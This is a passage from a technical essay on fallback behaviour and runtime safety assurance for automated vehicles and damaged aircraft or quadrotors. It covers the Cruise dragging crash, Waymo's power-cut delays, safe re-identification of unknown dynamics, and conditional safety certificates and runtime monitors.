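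This is the same principle as keeping the plant inside the fallback's recoverable set. It removes the need for a perfectly reliable connection, but engineers still need a model to determine where the dedicated system can stop the car.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two reports commissioned by Cruise. Times are relative to the taxi's impact with the pedestrian.

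| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| −0.25 s | The taxi sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It begins to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
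| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The pull-over was the harmful part of the fallback. Leaving a traffic lane makes sense after a minor side collision, and the taxi behaved as if it had been in one. It classified the collision using tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the system did not identify them as a person. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

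The crash shows that a minimal risk manoeuvre can cause severe harm when the car's perception of its surroundings is wrong, even if the car can carry out the manoeuvre as planned. The technical report found no hardware or software fault, and the taxi was able to brake to a stop, so the crash did not begin with a failure of vehicle dynamics. It therefore provides no evidence about how such a manoeuvre would work with weak brakes or damaged steering.

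Once the taxi started to move, the trapped pedestrian changed how the taxi responded to its motor. The system did not identify why the wheel was slipping, but the slip was enough to trigger the degraded mode. Without that mode, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. A monitor that compares expected and actual motion can be useful even when the system cannot explain the difference. The response was slow, however, because five seconds passed between the wheel spin and the final stop.

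Staying where it was would have required much less knowledge, because the taxi could keep its brakes on without knowing what it had hit. A stopped car in a traffic lane also creates risks, but we would only have to assume that the car would remain at rest to conclude that it would not drag anyone.

### Leaving a stop after a collision

The EU regulation might not have prevented the dragging, had it applied. After an accident, the system must aim to stop the vehicle and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the taxi did both. The regulation also requires confirmation before a vehicle resumes normal operation or leaves a minimal risk condition. This requirement may not have applied to the pull-over, because the taxi's first stop lasted only about a twentieth of a second and its system treated the pull-over as the way to reach a minimal risk condition. Even if the first stop had counted, the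 system's own checks can be enough for confirmation, and this system had misjudged the collision.

The EU regulation also allows an on-board or remote operator, after a minimal risk manoeuvre, to request that the vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The Cruise taxi reached 7.7 mph (about 12 km/h) during its pull-over, which it began without any request.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, an automated vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the system has located every nearby pedestrian, including any under the vehicle. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had already begun to pull over. They reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, so if the taxi had waited a few seconds, they might have been able to keep it stationary.

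The draft global regulation went further and required "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. The dragging would have broken that rule. The Alliance objected that police or other responders may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States, which could leave a car in a dangerous position. A fixed rule would avoid the need to diagnose the collision, but it works only if the place where the car first stops is acceptable until help comes.

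### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waiting for human help caused a different problem in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the resulting delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

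Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive ten. If a power cut raises the number received to 30, the backlog reaches 300 after half an hour, and a car that sends a new request then will wait 15 minutes. The arrangement may have worked for years because requests from different cars usually came at different times. The power cut affects many cars at once, so the assumption that staff will answer promptly becomes a common-mode assumption for the whole fleet.

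Waymo later paused its service and had its cars pull over and park. It has since begun giving them information about regional power cuts so that they need to make fewer requests. It gave no figures for how many cars had waited or for how long, so its account is better evidence for the cause of the delays than for their scale.

The taxis could still brake and steer, and Waymo's account contains no evidence that their dynamics models were wrong. Under the ISO standard, a temporary stop within the operational design domain is part of normal driving, so some of the waiting cars may not have entered a minimal risk condition. The incident does show that a stop that is reasonable for one car can cause harm when many cars stop together, especially if they block emergency vehicles.

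The two incidents make it hard to write a simple rule about leaving a stop. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved quickly after a collision. Requiring cars to wait for confirmation would help prevent a repeat of the Cruise crash, but could lead to more blocked streets during a power cut.

UN negotiators are now working on some of these problems. In papers from September and October 2026 listed on GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom raised questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition and what a vehicle must do after reaching one. It also suggested requirements for vehicles that do not receive expected remote support. The working group's final proposals for amending both UN texts are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

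## Learning a new model safely after the old one has failed

A damaged aircraft cannot stop and wait for repair as a car can, so its controller may need to learn a new dynamics model from data gathered after the old one failed. This step is called re-identification. Learning how the plant responds requires inputs that move it noticeably, but checking that those inputs are safe requires a valid model of that response, which the controller does not yet have.

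Doing nothing does not resolve the dilemma, because if every recorded input was zero, the data contain no information about what the inputs do (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020, *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems*).

### A plant with an unknown gain

Suppose the state of a plant follows

x(k+1) = x(k) + bu(k) + w(k),

where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. After a fault, the engineer knows only that the gain b lies somewhere between −2 and 2. Even its sign is unknown. The plant starts at x = 0.

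An input u can move the state by up to 2|u|, and the disturbance can add 0.1. The test is therefore safe if 2|u| + 0.1 ≤ 1, so the largest safe test is u = 0.45. The next state is 0.45b + w, and the controller can work backwards from it:

(x(1) − 0.1)/0.45 ≤ b ≤ (x(1) + 0.1)/0.45.

This interval is about 0.44 wide, compared with 4 for the original range. For example, if the plant moves to −0.36, b lies between −1.02 and −0.58. A smaller input would give a wider interval. With u = 0.05 the interval would be 4 wide, so the test might not narrow the range at all.

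If the state ends up more than 0.1 from the centre, the disturbance alone cannot have moved it that far, and the direction of movement shows the sign of b. Otherwise, the magnitude of b is at most 0.44, so the controller can safely try a larger input. If the state has not moved at all, the magnitude of b is at most 0.22, and the next test input can be nine times as large, provided the actuator can deliver it.

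If b is 0, no input has any effect, and disturbances that all push the same way could take the plant out of the safe set on the eleventh step. Because the engineer's range for b includes 0, no state is in the recoverable set before the test, so the calculation shows only that the test itself is safe.

Waiting makes the next test less useful, because the state may drift in the meantime:

| Distance from the centre | Largest safe test | Width of the interval for b |
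|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 4.0 |

### Choosing where each experiment starts

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, by Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, treats safe learning as a sequence of experiments. Each result can rule out some candidate systems. A state that was unsafe under one of those candidates may then be safe under all that remain, so the next experiment can start there.

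In one of their examples, a 2 × 2 matrix A turns the state (x₁, x₂) into the next state. The entries on its diagonal lie between 1 and 2, the other two lie between 0 and 1, and both coordinates of the state must stay between 1 and 3. The only starting state that is safe for every such matrix is (1, 1). Suppose the plant moves from there to (1, 2):

1. The entries in the first row add up to 1, so they must be 1 and 0.
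2. The entries in the second row add up to 2, so they are t and 2 − t for some t between 0 and 1.
3. The state (2, 1) is now a safe place to start, because it leads to (2, 2 + t), which is within the limits for every possible t.
4. The plant moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3), so t = 1 and the engineer knows the whole matrix.

An engineer who had to choose every experiment in advance could use only (1, 1) and would never learn t.

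For any linear plant with n state variables, a similar procedure either finds the exact dynamics in at most n one-step experiments or proves that safe learning is impossible. Before each experiment, it looks for a safe starting state that is not a linear combination of those already tried. If none exists, the engineer can already predict the outcome of every safe experiment. In 100 random examples with four state variables, the procedure learned the dynamics in four experiments every time.

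These exact results assume noiseless measurements and no disturbances, though Ahmadi and colleagues also calculate safe starting states when the noise and disturbances have known bounds. The engineer must also be able to choose the state from which each experiment starts, which is a harder requirement to meet after a failure. That may be possible on a test bench, but an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail must start from its current state. The initial set of candidate models must also contain the damaged plant's dynamics.

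### Small test inputs within one run

In *Control-Oriented Learning on the Fly*, Ornik, Israel and Topcu (2017) consider a plant that gets only one run. Their method makes small "wiggles" in the controls to see what happens, as a driver might in an unfamiliar vehicle. As in Shafa and Ornik's later work on guaranteed reachable sets, the plant's velocity is f(x) + G(x)u and the engineer knows how quickly f and G can vary, but here the engineer also knows limits on their size.

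With a single input, two measurements are enough to estimate the local dynamics. Suppose the plant moves 0.020 m in 0.01 seconds with u = 0, and 0.023 m in the next 0.01 seconds with u = 0.1. Its velocities are 2.0 and 2.3 m/s, so f is about 2 and G is about 3. With m inputs, the controller needs m + 1 such measurements. It then chooses the input that seems best at that moment, applies it with new wiggles added, and repeats.

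The limits on f and G help with the dilemma because they cap the plant's speed. If the plant cannot move faster than 20 m/s, a test lasting 0.02 seconds moves it at most 0.4 m, whatever the input. The test is safe if the plant has that much room and can still recover afterwards.

The effects of short, small tests are also hard to measure. In the example above, an error of 1 mm in one of the two distances would change the estimate of G by 1. Ornik and colleagues assume perfect measurements, but even then their error grows if the wiggles become smaller without becoming shorter. They prove a limit on how far each choice of input falls short of the best one available, but describe the limit as very rough. For one of their examples, a nonlinear oscillator, keeping this limit below 1 would require each wiggle to last about 10⁻¹³ time units.

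The limit also does not guarantee safety. The controller optimises only its current direction, and moving away from an obstacle as fast as possible may take the plant into a region where the dynamics force it back towards the obstacle.

Another simulation involved a Boeing 747 with damage that made its pitch erratic, flying level at 100 feet. The controller tested its inputs for 0.0001 seconds in every tenth of a second. The aircraft climbed to about 1,000 feet in roughly 75 seconds and eventually settled near 960, briefly exceeding its limits on pitch and climb rate on the way. The designers had told the controller which measurements to increase or decrease, based on the usual effects of the elevator and the engines. Damage that reversed one of those effects could have made these instructions wrong. The simulation used a rule for choosing inputs that the error theorem does not cover, so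 it is evidence that the method can work but not an application of the proof.

### Using every measurement from the run

Djeumou and colleagues allow for measurement errors of known size and keep a range of possible values for f and G instead of a single estimate. Suppose that, at some state, f is between −1 and 1 and G is between 0 and 4. If the controller applies u = 0.5 and measures a velocity of 2.5 m/s, then f + 0.5G = 2.5, so f must be at least 0.5 and G at least 3. If it had applied u = 0, the measurement would have determined f but not narrowed the range for G.

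The algorithm then uses the limits on how quickly f and G vary to extend these ranges to nearby states. If G changes by at most 0.2 per metre, it lies between 2.6 and 4.4 two metres away. The algorithm combines the ranges from all its measurements to calculate a set that is certain to contain the plant's future states. Basic physics can shrink this set. In an aircraft, for example, the pitch angle changes at exactly the pitch rate, so the algorithm does not have to learn that relationship.

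An engineer could use this set to reject any input that might lead to an unsafe state. The controller that Djeumou and colleagues tested is less cautious because it chooses inputs according to either the best outcome in the set or one near its middle. They mention a worst-case version only as a possible alternative. Their simulation of the damaged 747 began with ten samples recorded under random inputs, so it did not address whether those first inputs were safe.

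Vinod, Israel and Topcu (2022) prove in *On-the-fly control of unknown nonlinear systems with sublinear regret* that the average gap between their controller's choices and the best one-step choices shrinks towards zero over a long run. This does not rule out a serious mistake early on, when a damaged plant may be least able to tolerate one.

### A quadrotor that learns while falling

*Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw* (Blaha, Smeur and Remes, 2024) describes the shortest practical demonstration. The quadrotor had to learn 52 parameters in the air, including how strongly each motor turned it and how quickly each motor responded.

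In the experiments, a controller with the correct parameters first flew the quadrotor onto an arc 3.5 to 4 m high and set it rotating at up to 10 radians per second. The motors slowed down for 250 milliseconds. The learning software then started with all its estimates at zero and tested each motor in turn with two sudden steps and a decreasing ramp. After 450 milliseconds of tests, a new controller using the estimated parameters took over.

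The tests had to be strong enough to stand out from sensor noise. But less than a tenth of a second of extreme motor input can spin a quadrotor faster than 2,000 degrees per second, the most its gyroscope can measure. The quadrotor would then lose track of which way was up and be unable to recover. The software therefore divided the gyroscope's remaining range among the motors it still had to test, and cut a test short if the rotation exceeded that motor's share. It could enforce this limit from the gyroscope readings without knowing the 52 parameters. Blaha and colleagues rejected a more efficient pattern of test inputs because they could not easily guarantee its safety on an unknown vehicle.

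The quadrotor stabilised itself in all 57 launches, though suitable logs exist only for the last 20. In a typical recovery, it brought its rotation under control within 200 milliseconds of the switch. The software also stabilised all 1,000 quadrotors in a simulation that varied their shapes and motors, and its parameter errors were typically below 10%.

The quadrotor was undamaged. Its software assumed four upward-pointing rotors, a known position and orientation for the motion sensor, and a known form for the equations. It also received accurate motor speeds. A broken arm or a loose sensor could violate these assumptions.

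The vehicle also lost height while learning. An object falling from rest drops about 1 m in 450 milliseconds and about 2 m in 650, so the same procedure would probably be too slow for a quadrotor hovering a metre above the ground.

### Recovery after damage

A controller designed for a particular kind of fault can recover in less space. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), a hovering quadrotor lost the use of one rotor when its propeller struck a sponge. The system detected the failure and reconfigured its controller. The quadrotor fell from 1.0 m to 0.45 m, then climbed back to 1.0 m while spinning at 11 radians per second. In two further tests, a motor stopped while the quadrotor was flying a figure of eight at 1 m/s, and the quadrotor stayed within 0.34 m of its path.

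These recoveries are closer to a real emergency than Blaha and colleagues' launches are, but the fault was anticipated. The paper acknowledges that unmodelled aerodynamic effects and degraded sensors could still affect flight after a failure.

Adaptive controllers can also shorten recovery without learning a full model. *Robust and Agile Quadrotor Flight via Adaptive Unwinding-Free Quaternion Sliding Mode Control* (2025) compares an adaptive controller with a fixed version on quadrotors thrown upside down. The adaptive version recovered in 1.04 seconds on average and the fixed version in 1.67 seconds. The quadrotors were undamaged, and the averages cover ten successful throws for each controller, so they do not show how often either failed.

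An earlier warning would leave more room for tests. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) looks for a rise in lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it, in quadrotors with damaged rotors. This autocorrelation tends to rise when a plant recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Calculating it requires no dynamics model, but the increases were small and not statistically clear in every comparison.

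### When the primary controller may return

Stabilising a plant is easier than justifying a return to normal operation. Blaha and colleagues fitted maximum motor speeds 17% to 28% higher than those they had measured on the bench. They suspect that airflow in flight caused the difference, and conclude that their motor model probably does not hold in all conditions. The model was good enough to stop a tumble, but its success there is not evidence that it would support a safety guarantee at high speed.

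Before the primary controller returns, the new model should explain the data from before the failure as well as the data since. Suppose the plant with the unknown gain used to have b = 1, and the test after the fault puts b between −1.02 and −0.58. A model with b = −0.8 fits the latest step but contradicts the earlier record. The engineer needs an explanation that fits both, such as a repair that reversed the motor's wires at a particular time. Without one, the engineer can't rule out that b depends on something the model omits, such as temperature, and could change back.

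The engineer should also test the model on data not used to fit it. A convenient test here is to apply u = −0.45, the reverse of the first input. This cancels the earlier movement whatever b is, so the plant should return to within 0.2 of the centre, the largest combined effect of two disturbances. If it ends up at 0.4 instead, b has changed between the two steps or depends on the state, or the disturbance bound is wrong. A successful return supports the form of the model but does not narrow the estimate of b, so the engineer must also test other inputs at the states where the primary controller will operate.

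Finally, relearning safely requires a reason to think the dynamics have stopped changing. A crack may still be growing, or a brake still heating up. If b could rise by 0.05 per step, an interval from −1.02 to −0.58 would include zero after 12 steps, and the controller could no longer be sure that its input had any effect. A repair, an inspection or a physical limit on the fault can provide that reason. A run of accurate predictions is weaker evidence, because predictions may also be accurate while a fault grows slowly.

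If the new model passes, the engineer still has to recompute the recoverable set and check that the plant is inside it. The primary controller may have to operate within tighter limits than before.

Cherenson and Panagou's adjustable disturbance bound could help the engineer monitor a model that keeps learning. Their method sets the bound from a threshold, which it compares with the largest error the model has accumulated over any part of a recent period. If the engineer accepts a miss rate of 10%, the threshold rises by nine units after each miss and falls by one unit after each success, so it stays level only if about one prediction in ten misses.

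This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it allows several misses in a row just after the primary controller returns, when there are few results to calibrate the threshold. It also assumes a limit on how quickly the model's error can change, and a sudden second failure could exceed that limit. The method can adjust the bound once the primary controller is back, but it does not establish that the return was safe.

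### When waiting is unsafe

Some plants do not allow time for any of these checks. Consider the unstable plant

x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + bu(k),

with the safe set |x| ≤ 1 and no disturbance. The engineer knows that b is either 1 or −1.

A small input can reveal b safely, as with the cart whose wires might be reversed. At x = 0.6, u = 0.1 moves the state to 1.0 if b is 1 and to 0.8 if b is −1. If the controller applies no input, the state moves to 0.9. Another step without input would take it to 1.35, and no single input at 0.9 is safe for both values of b. The controller must therefore learn the sign of b while x is below two-thirds.

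Past that point, no safe test exists, and the controller has to act on the best available estimate of b. If the engineer has a credence of 0.95 that b is 1, then by that credence the matching input keeps the plant safe with probability 0.95. This is weaker than a guarantee, and the credence has to account for the failure that has just occurred.

A pilot in a damaged aircraft may face a similar choice, because the fuel or control power needed to reach a runway may run out while the pilot tests the controls. Ornik notes that an input leading to the chosen destination may not exist, and that even if one does, it may be impossible to learn in flight. Testing is worthwhile only while the pilot can still use the result. A test that takes ten seconds and loses 300 feet of altitude is reasonable at 10,000 feet, but at 400 feet the pilot may do better to keep a control setting that is working, even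 without knowing why.

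## Safety certificates that change during operation

After a primary model fails, a safety system may have only seconds to determine which safety claims still apply. Engineers set out these claims in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the new UN rules on automated driving rely on. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes the safety case as a web of interdependent parts, in which one change may require many others. Engineers struggle to find all the necessary changes in poorly structured documents.

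The search becomes mechanical if engineers record the assumptions behind every claim. Suppose a car's safety case contains three claims:

- From 20 m/s, the car stops in about 33 m. This uses the assumption that its brakes deliver at least 6 m/s².
- The car can safely drive at 20 m/s wherever it can see 60 m of clear road. This uses the first claim.
- The car never exceeds 20 m/s. This uses the assumption that its speed limiter works.

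If a measurement shows that the braking figure is wrong, the first two claims are no longer justified, but the third still is. If the engineer also had a separate argument for the second claim, for example that an independent emergency brake can stop the car within 60 m, the second claim would still be justified too.

### Conditional safety certificates

Schneider and Trapp developed a version of this record that a machine can evaluate while it runs. A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, lists the guarantees that a system can offer and the conditions for each. Safety experts check the argument for every guarantee before they issue the certificate, so during operation the machine only has to find out which conditions hold. There are two kinds of condition:

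- A demand is a safety property that another system must guarantee.
- Runtime evidence is any check with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a satellite position places the machine in a particular field.

AND and OR gates connect these conditions to each guarantee. There are no NOT gates, so losing a condition can remove guarantees but never add one. The guarantees are ranked, and the machine uses the best one whose conditions hold.

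One application is a tractor with a round baler, a machine that rolls cut hay into bales. The baler controls the tractor's speed and steering, although different companies may have made the two and nobody may have assessed that particular pair. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself. Near homes, the protection against this must meet level d on the industry's scale of rigour, while in remote places the lower level c is enough. A simplified certificate for the baler could offer three guarantees:

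- Full automation anywhere, if the tractor guarantees level d.
- Full automation in remote fields, if the tractor guarantees at least level c and its satellite position places it in such a field.
- No automatic steering and no automatic start from standstill, with no runtime conditions.

If a tractor that guarantees only level c loses its satellite signal, the baler drops from the second guarantee to the third. Even the third depends on assumptions that the experts settled in advance, for example that the baler's software can reliably stop sending steering commands. ConSerts work best where engineers know beforehand which kinds of machines may connect and how they will interact.

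### Three certificates for the braking car

The braking car needs one certificate for each of the three assumption levels. All three certificates assume the speedometer is accurate and nothing pushes the car forward. In the table, the brakes are fully applied and v is the car's speed when the guarantee is evaluated.

| Level | Guarantee | Further assumptions | After a reading of 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
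| 1 | The car stops within v²/12 metres | The brakes act at once and deliver at least 6 m/s² | Withdrawn |
| 2 | The car stops within v²/4 metres | The brakes act at once and deliver at least 2 m/s² | Remains |
| 3 | The car never goes faster than v | The brakes never add speed | Remains |

Suppose the car starts full braking at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle. Between 1 and 1.5 seconds later, the speedometer shows the speed falling from 16 to 14 m/s. Each reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, so the average deceleration was between 3.6 and 4.4 m/s², which contradicts level 1. The measurement began one second after the command, so a short delay in the brakes cannot explain the low deceleration. If the engineer has separate grounds to trust the speedometer and knows the road is flat, the brakes must be weak, and the other two certificates remain.

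A different fault would require withdrawing a different set of certificates. If the brakes were strong but late, levels 1 and 2 would be withdrawn, because both assume that the brakes act at once. Level 3 would remain, because late braking adds no speed. If the speedometer were wrong, all three would be withdrawn. When the evidence fits several explanations, the cautious rule is to keep only the certificates that hold under all of them.

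The car is now travelling at 14 m/s, about 34.5 m from the obstacle. Level 2 guarantees a stop within 49 m, so the car could still hit the obstacle, but at no more than about 7.6 m/s. Level 3 guarantees that the car takes at least 2.4 seconds to reach the obstacle. If the deceleration stays at 4 m/s², the car will stop 10 m short of the obstacle, and an engineer might be tempted to issue a new certificate saying so.

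The reading cannot support a certificate because it covers only half a second of one stop, and a certificate needs a minimum deceleration for the road ahead. If the last 20 m are icy and allow only 1 m/s², the car will produce the same reading and then hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s. For the same reason, the reading does not establish level 2's figure of 2 m/s². Level 2 remains because the reading is consistent with it, but the engineer needs other support for it, such as tests of damaged brakes on wet roads and a sensor that detects ice.

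The software should also keep level 1 withdrawn until someone has repaired the brakes or justified a new model. If the runtime evidence for level 1 is "the latest reading was at least 6 m/s²", a later reading of 6.5 would restore the certificate. But level 1 assumes strong braking at every moment of every stop, and an earlier reading has already violated that assumption.

### Dynamic assurance cases

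Yes-or-no conditions are too coarse for evidence that builds up gradually. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposed that engineers manage a safety case throughout a system's life. Later versions, called dynamic assurance cases, include probabilities that the system calculates while it runs.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, warn against frequently changing the argument itself, because an argument that needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with. Conditional claims avoid this problem. "If the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², the car stops from 20 m/s in about 33 m" remains valid after the brakes weaken, and only the status of its assumption changes.

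Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, implemented part of such a safety case for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers. The case claims that this distance is less than 2 m.

A separate probabilistic model uses the network's estimates, the images and a test for unfamiliar images to calculate the probability that the claim is true now and over the next two seconds. The system withdraws the claim if the probability of being 2 m or more away reaches 30%, and uses the result to choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping.

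Asaadi and colleagues tested the probabilistic model in a flight simulator. One of the neural networks had trained only on images from clear weather. Under an overcast sky, its estimates identified 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centreline, while the probabilistic model identified 99%. The probabilistic model also withdrew the claim in 20% of the cases in which it was true, which could cause unnecessary stops. The tests varied the weather and time of day but not how the aircraft responded to steering, so they do not show whether the model would detect a change in the plant.

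Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect claims and safety measures to data from operation so that a safety case can be updated between missions. In their illustrative example, a mechanism for switching off the neural network works in 24 of 32 tests, a success rate of 0.75. Operators then relax it to save time on the runway, and it fails on four of ten occasions, which lowers the estimated success rate to 30/42, or about 0.71. This lower rate and a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured together raise the calculated risk of leaving the runway by 49%.

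The figure of 0.71 mixes results from before and after the change. The ten later occasions alone give 0.6, and with ten times as many earlier tests, the estimate would have fallen only from 0.75 to 0.745. Pooling the results makes sense if the mechanism has stayed the same, but after an invalidation the older data may describe a different plant.

Connecting the monitors to the safety case also takes work. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors for NASA's experimental mapping rovers, which the team generated from requirements in the rovers' safety case. When the team moved a rover on and off a table, a monitor counted implausible jumps in the rover's estimated position. Ground controllers can see such results, but the data do not yet feed into the safety case.

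### Checking the assumptions of a proof

Runtime evidence is only as good as the test behind it. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive tests from a verified model by theorem proving, so that passing a test provably means that the proof applies. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most m litres, and at least once every ε seconds a controller chooses the net flow f into it. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

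- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. If the tank holds x litres, f must lie between −1 and (m − x)/ε litres per second.
- The model monitor checks whether the latest two measurements fit the model. The volume must have changed by f times the time between them.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the plant deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

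Suppose a tank with a limit of m = 10 litres holds x = 9.4 litres, and the controller's time step is ε = 1 second. The controller monitor accepts an inflow of 0.5 litres per second because the tank would hold 9.9 litres after one second. But if the real flow may exceed the model's by 0.2 litres per second, the tank could reach 10.1 litres. The prediction monitor therefore rejects the command, and a fail-safe controller can drain the tank instead.

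*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of self-driving cars, explains that the safety proof applies to the new state when the measurements satisfy the model monitor. If the measurements violate the monitor, the plant is still safe at that moment provided that the prediction monitor accepted the previous command and the deviation stayed within its bound. After that, safety depends on the fail-safe action. Mitsch and Platzer can prove this action safe only if the real plant's deviation from the model is bounded, and otherwise describe it as best-effort mitigation.

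The fail-safe action must also be strong enough to counter the deviation. Draining the tank at 1 litre per second overcomes an unexpected inflow of 0.2 litres per second. If a burst pipe adds 1.5 litres per second, the model monitor will detect the difference, but the tank will keep filling at 0.5 litres per second even with the drain fully open.

Timing is also a problem. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, distinguish between bad commands and wrong models. Software can discard a bad command before it reaches the plant, so the fallback restores the guarantee completely. A monitor can detect a wrong model only from what the plant has already done. For this case, they prove that the fallback would have worked in the model if it had stepped in when the violation started, but the monitor detects the violation only after that.

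The condition for switching therefore needs a margin, as in the Simplex example. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues found while proving a braking example that they also had to limit the time between checks. A car at 20 m/s that checks every half second travels 10 m between checks. If its fallback needs 100 m to stop, the car must start braking when it has 110 m left.

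Some assumptions go untested for a long time. Gentle braking gives no evidence about a car's full braking force, so the first measurement may come in an emergency. A short, hard brake test at the start of each journey would give earlier warning of most faults, though not of brakes that fade later.

### Combining uncertain monitors

Often a monitor can only estimate the probability that an assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such estimates in three steps:

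1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down a logical formula for the combination that is sufficient for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that the assumption holds about 90% of the time when the monitor gives 0.9.
3. Combine the monitors' outputs with a function that suits the formula, such as the product if every assumption must hold.

If the monitors for brake condition and road grip give 0.95 and 0.9, the product is 0.855. A system that requires 0.9 would switch to its fallback, although each monitor alone meets the threshold. Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle, both with neural-network controllers. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

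The method treats the assumptions as conditionally independent, and how much this matters depends on the formula. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9. If safety needs both, independence gives 0.81, while the true figure must lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so the estimate overstates the probability of safety by at most 0.01. If either one is enough, as with a primary controller and a separate fallback, independence gives 0.99, but shared causes of failure could make the true figure as low as 0.9.

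Monitors can also share a faulty sensor, even when the assumptions they check are unrelated. A ConSert can include runtime evidence obtained by tracing two services back through the systems they use to look for a common component. This check would find a shared speedometer but would miss two separate speedometers that both give false readings on ice.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

A certificate responds only to the conditions written into it. If the level 2 certificate did not require that nothing pushes the car forward, it would stay in force while a lorry pushed the car from behind. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy decide what to monitor by analysing the safety argument. This helps to find unmonitored assumptions that the argument uses, but the analysis is likely to miss any assumption that the argument leaves out.

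Testing the whole model offers some protection. ModelPlex's model monitor compares the plant's motion with the model's prediction, so it could detect the push from the lorry as unexplained acceleration even if nobody had anticipated a lorry. It would not identify the cause, so the cautious response would be to withdraw every certificate that relies on the model of the car's motion.

Unlisted assumptions are a particular concern for learned components because designers may not know what these components depend on. Zheng, Ruchkin and their co-authors (2026) propose giving each learned component a contract that states its assumptions, such as sensor quality and weather. The component would output "unknown" or a degraded status when an assumption fails. Engineers would revise the contract as the component, its training data and its surroundings change. *Towards Continuous Assurance With Formal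 Verification And Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly proposes one traceable process for design, operation and later updates.

Safety certificates that change during operation are mostly proposals so far. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect that combining extensions to conventional methods may partly close the gaps in safety arguments for autonomous AI. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which concerns robots that work alongside people, notes that dynamic safety cases still have few practical applications.

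### When the remaining guarantee is too weak

A certificate can work as designed and still degrade until it is useless. The baler's lowest guarantee is useful because a farmer can take over the steering. Braking will not make the car go faster, but that is all its lowest guarantee promises, which is little help to anyone in its path.

Designers can respond by choosing the weakest guarantee they will accept and changing how the plant operates while that guarantee still holds. Suppose the car measures a deceleration of 4 m/s² during a routine stop on an empty road, so it loses level 1 while in no danger. If it drives on, it should stay below the level 2 limit of 15.5 m/s wherever visibility is only 60 m. If a later stop also refutes level 2, no speed is low enough to guarantee a stop, so once the car comes to rest it should stay parked until someone repairs it.
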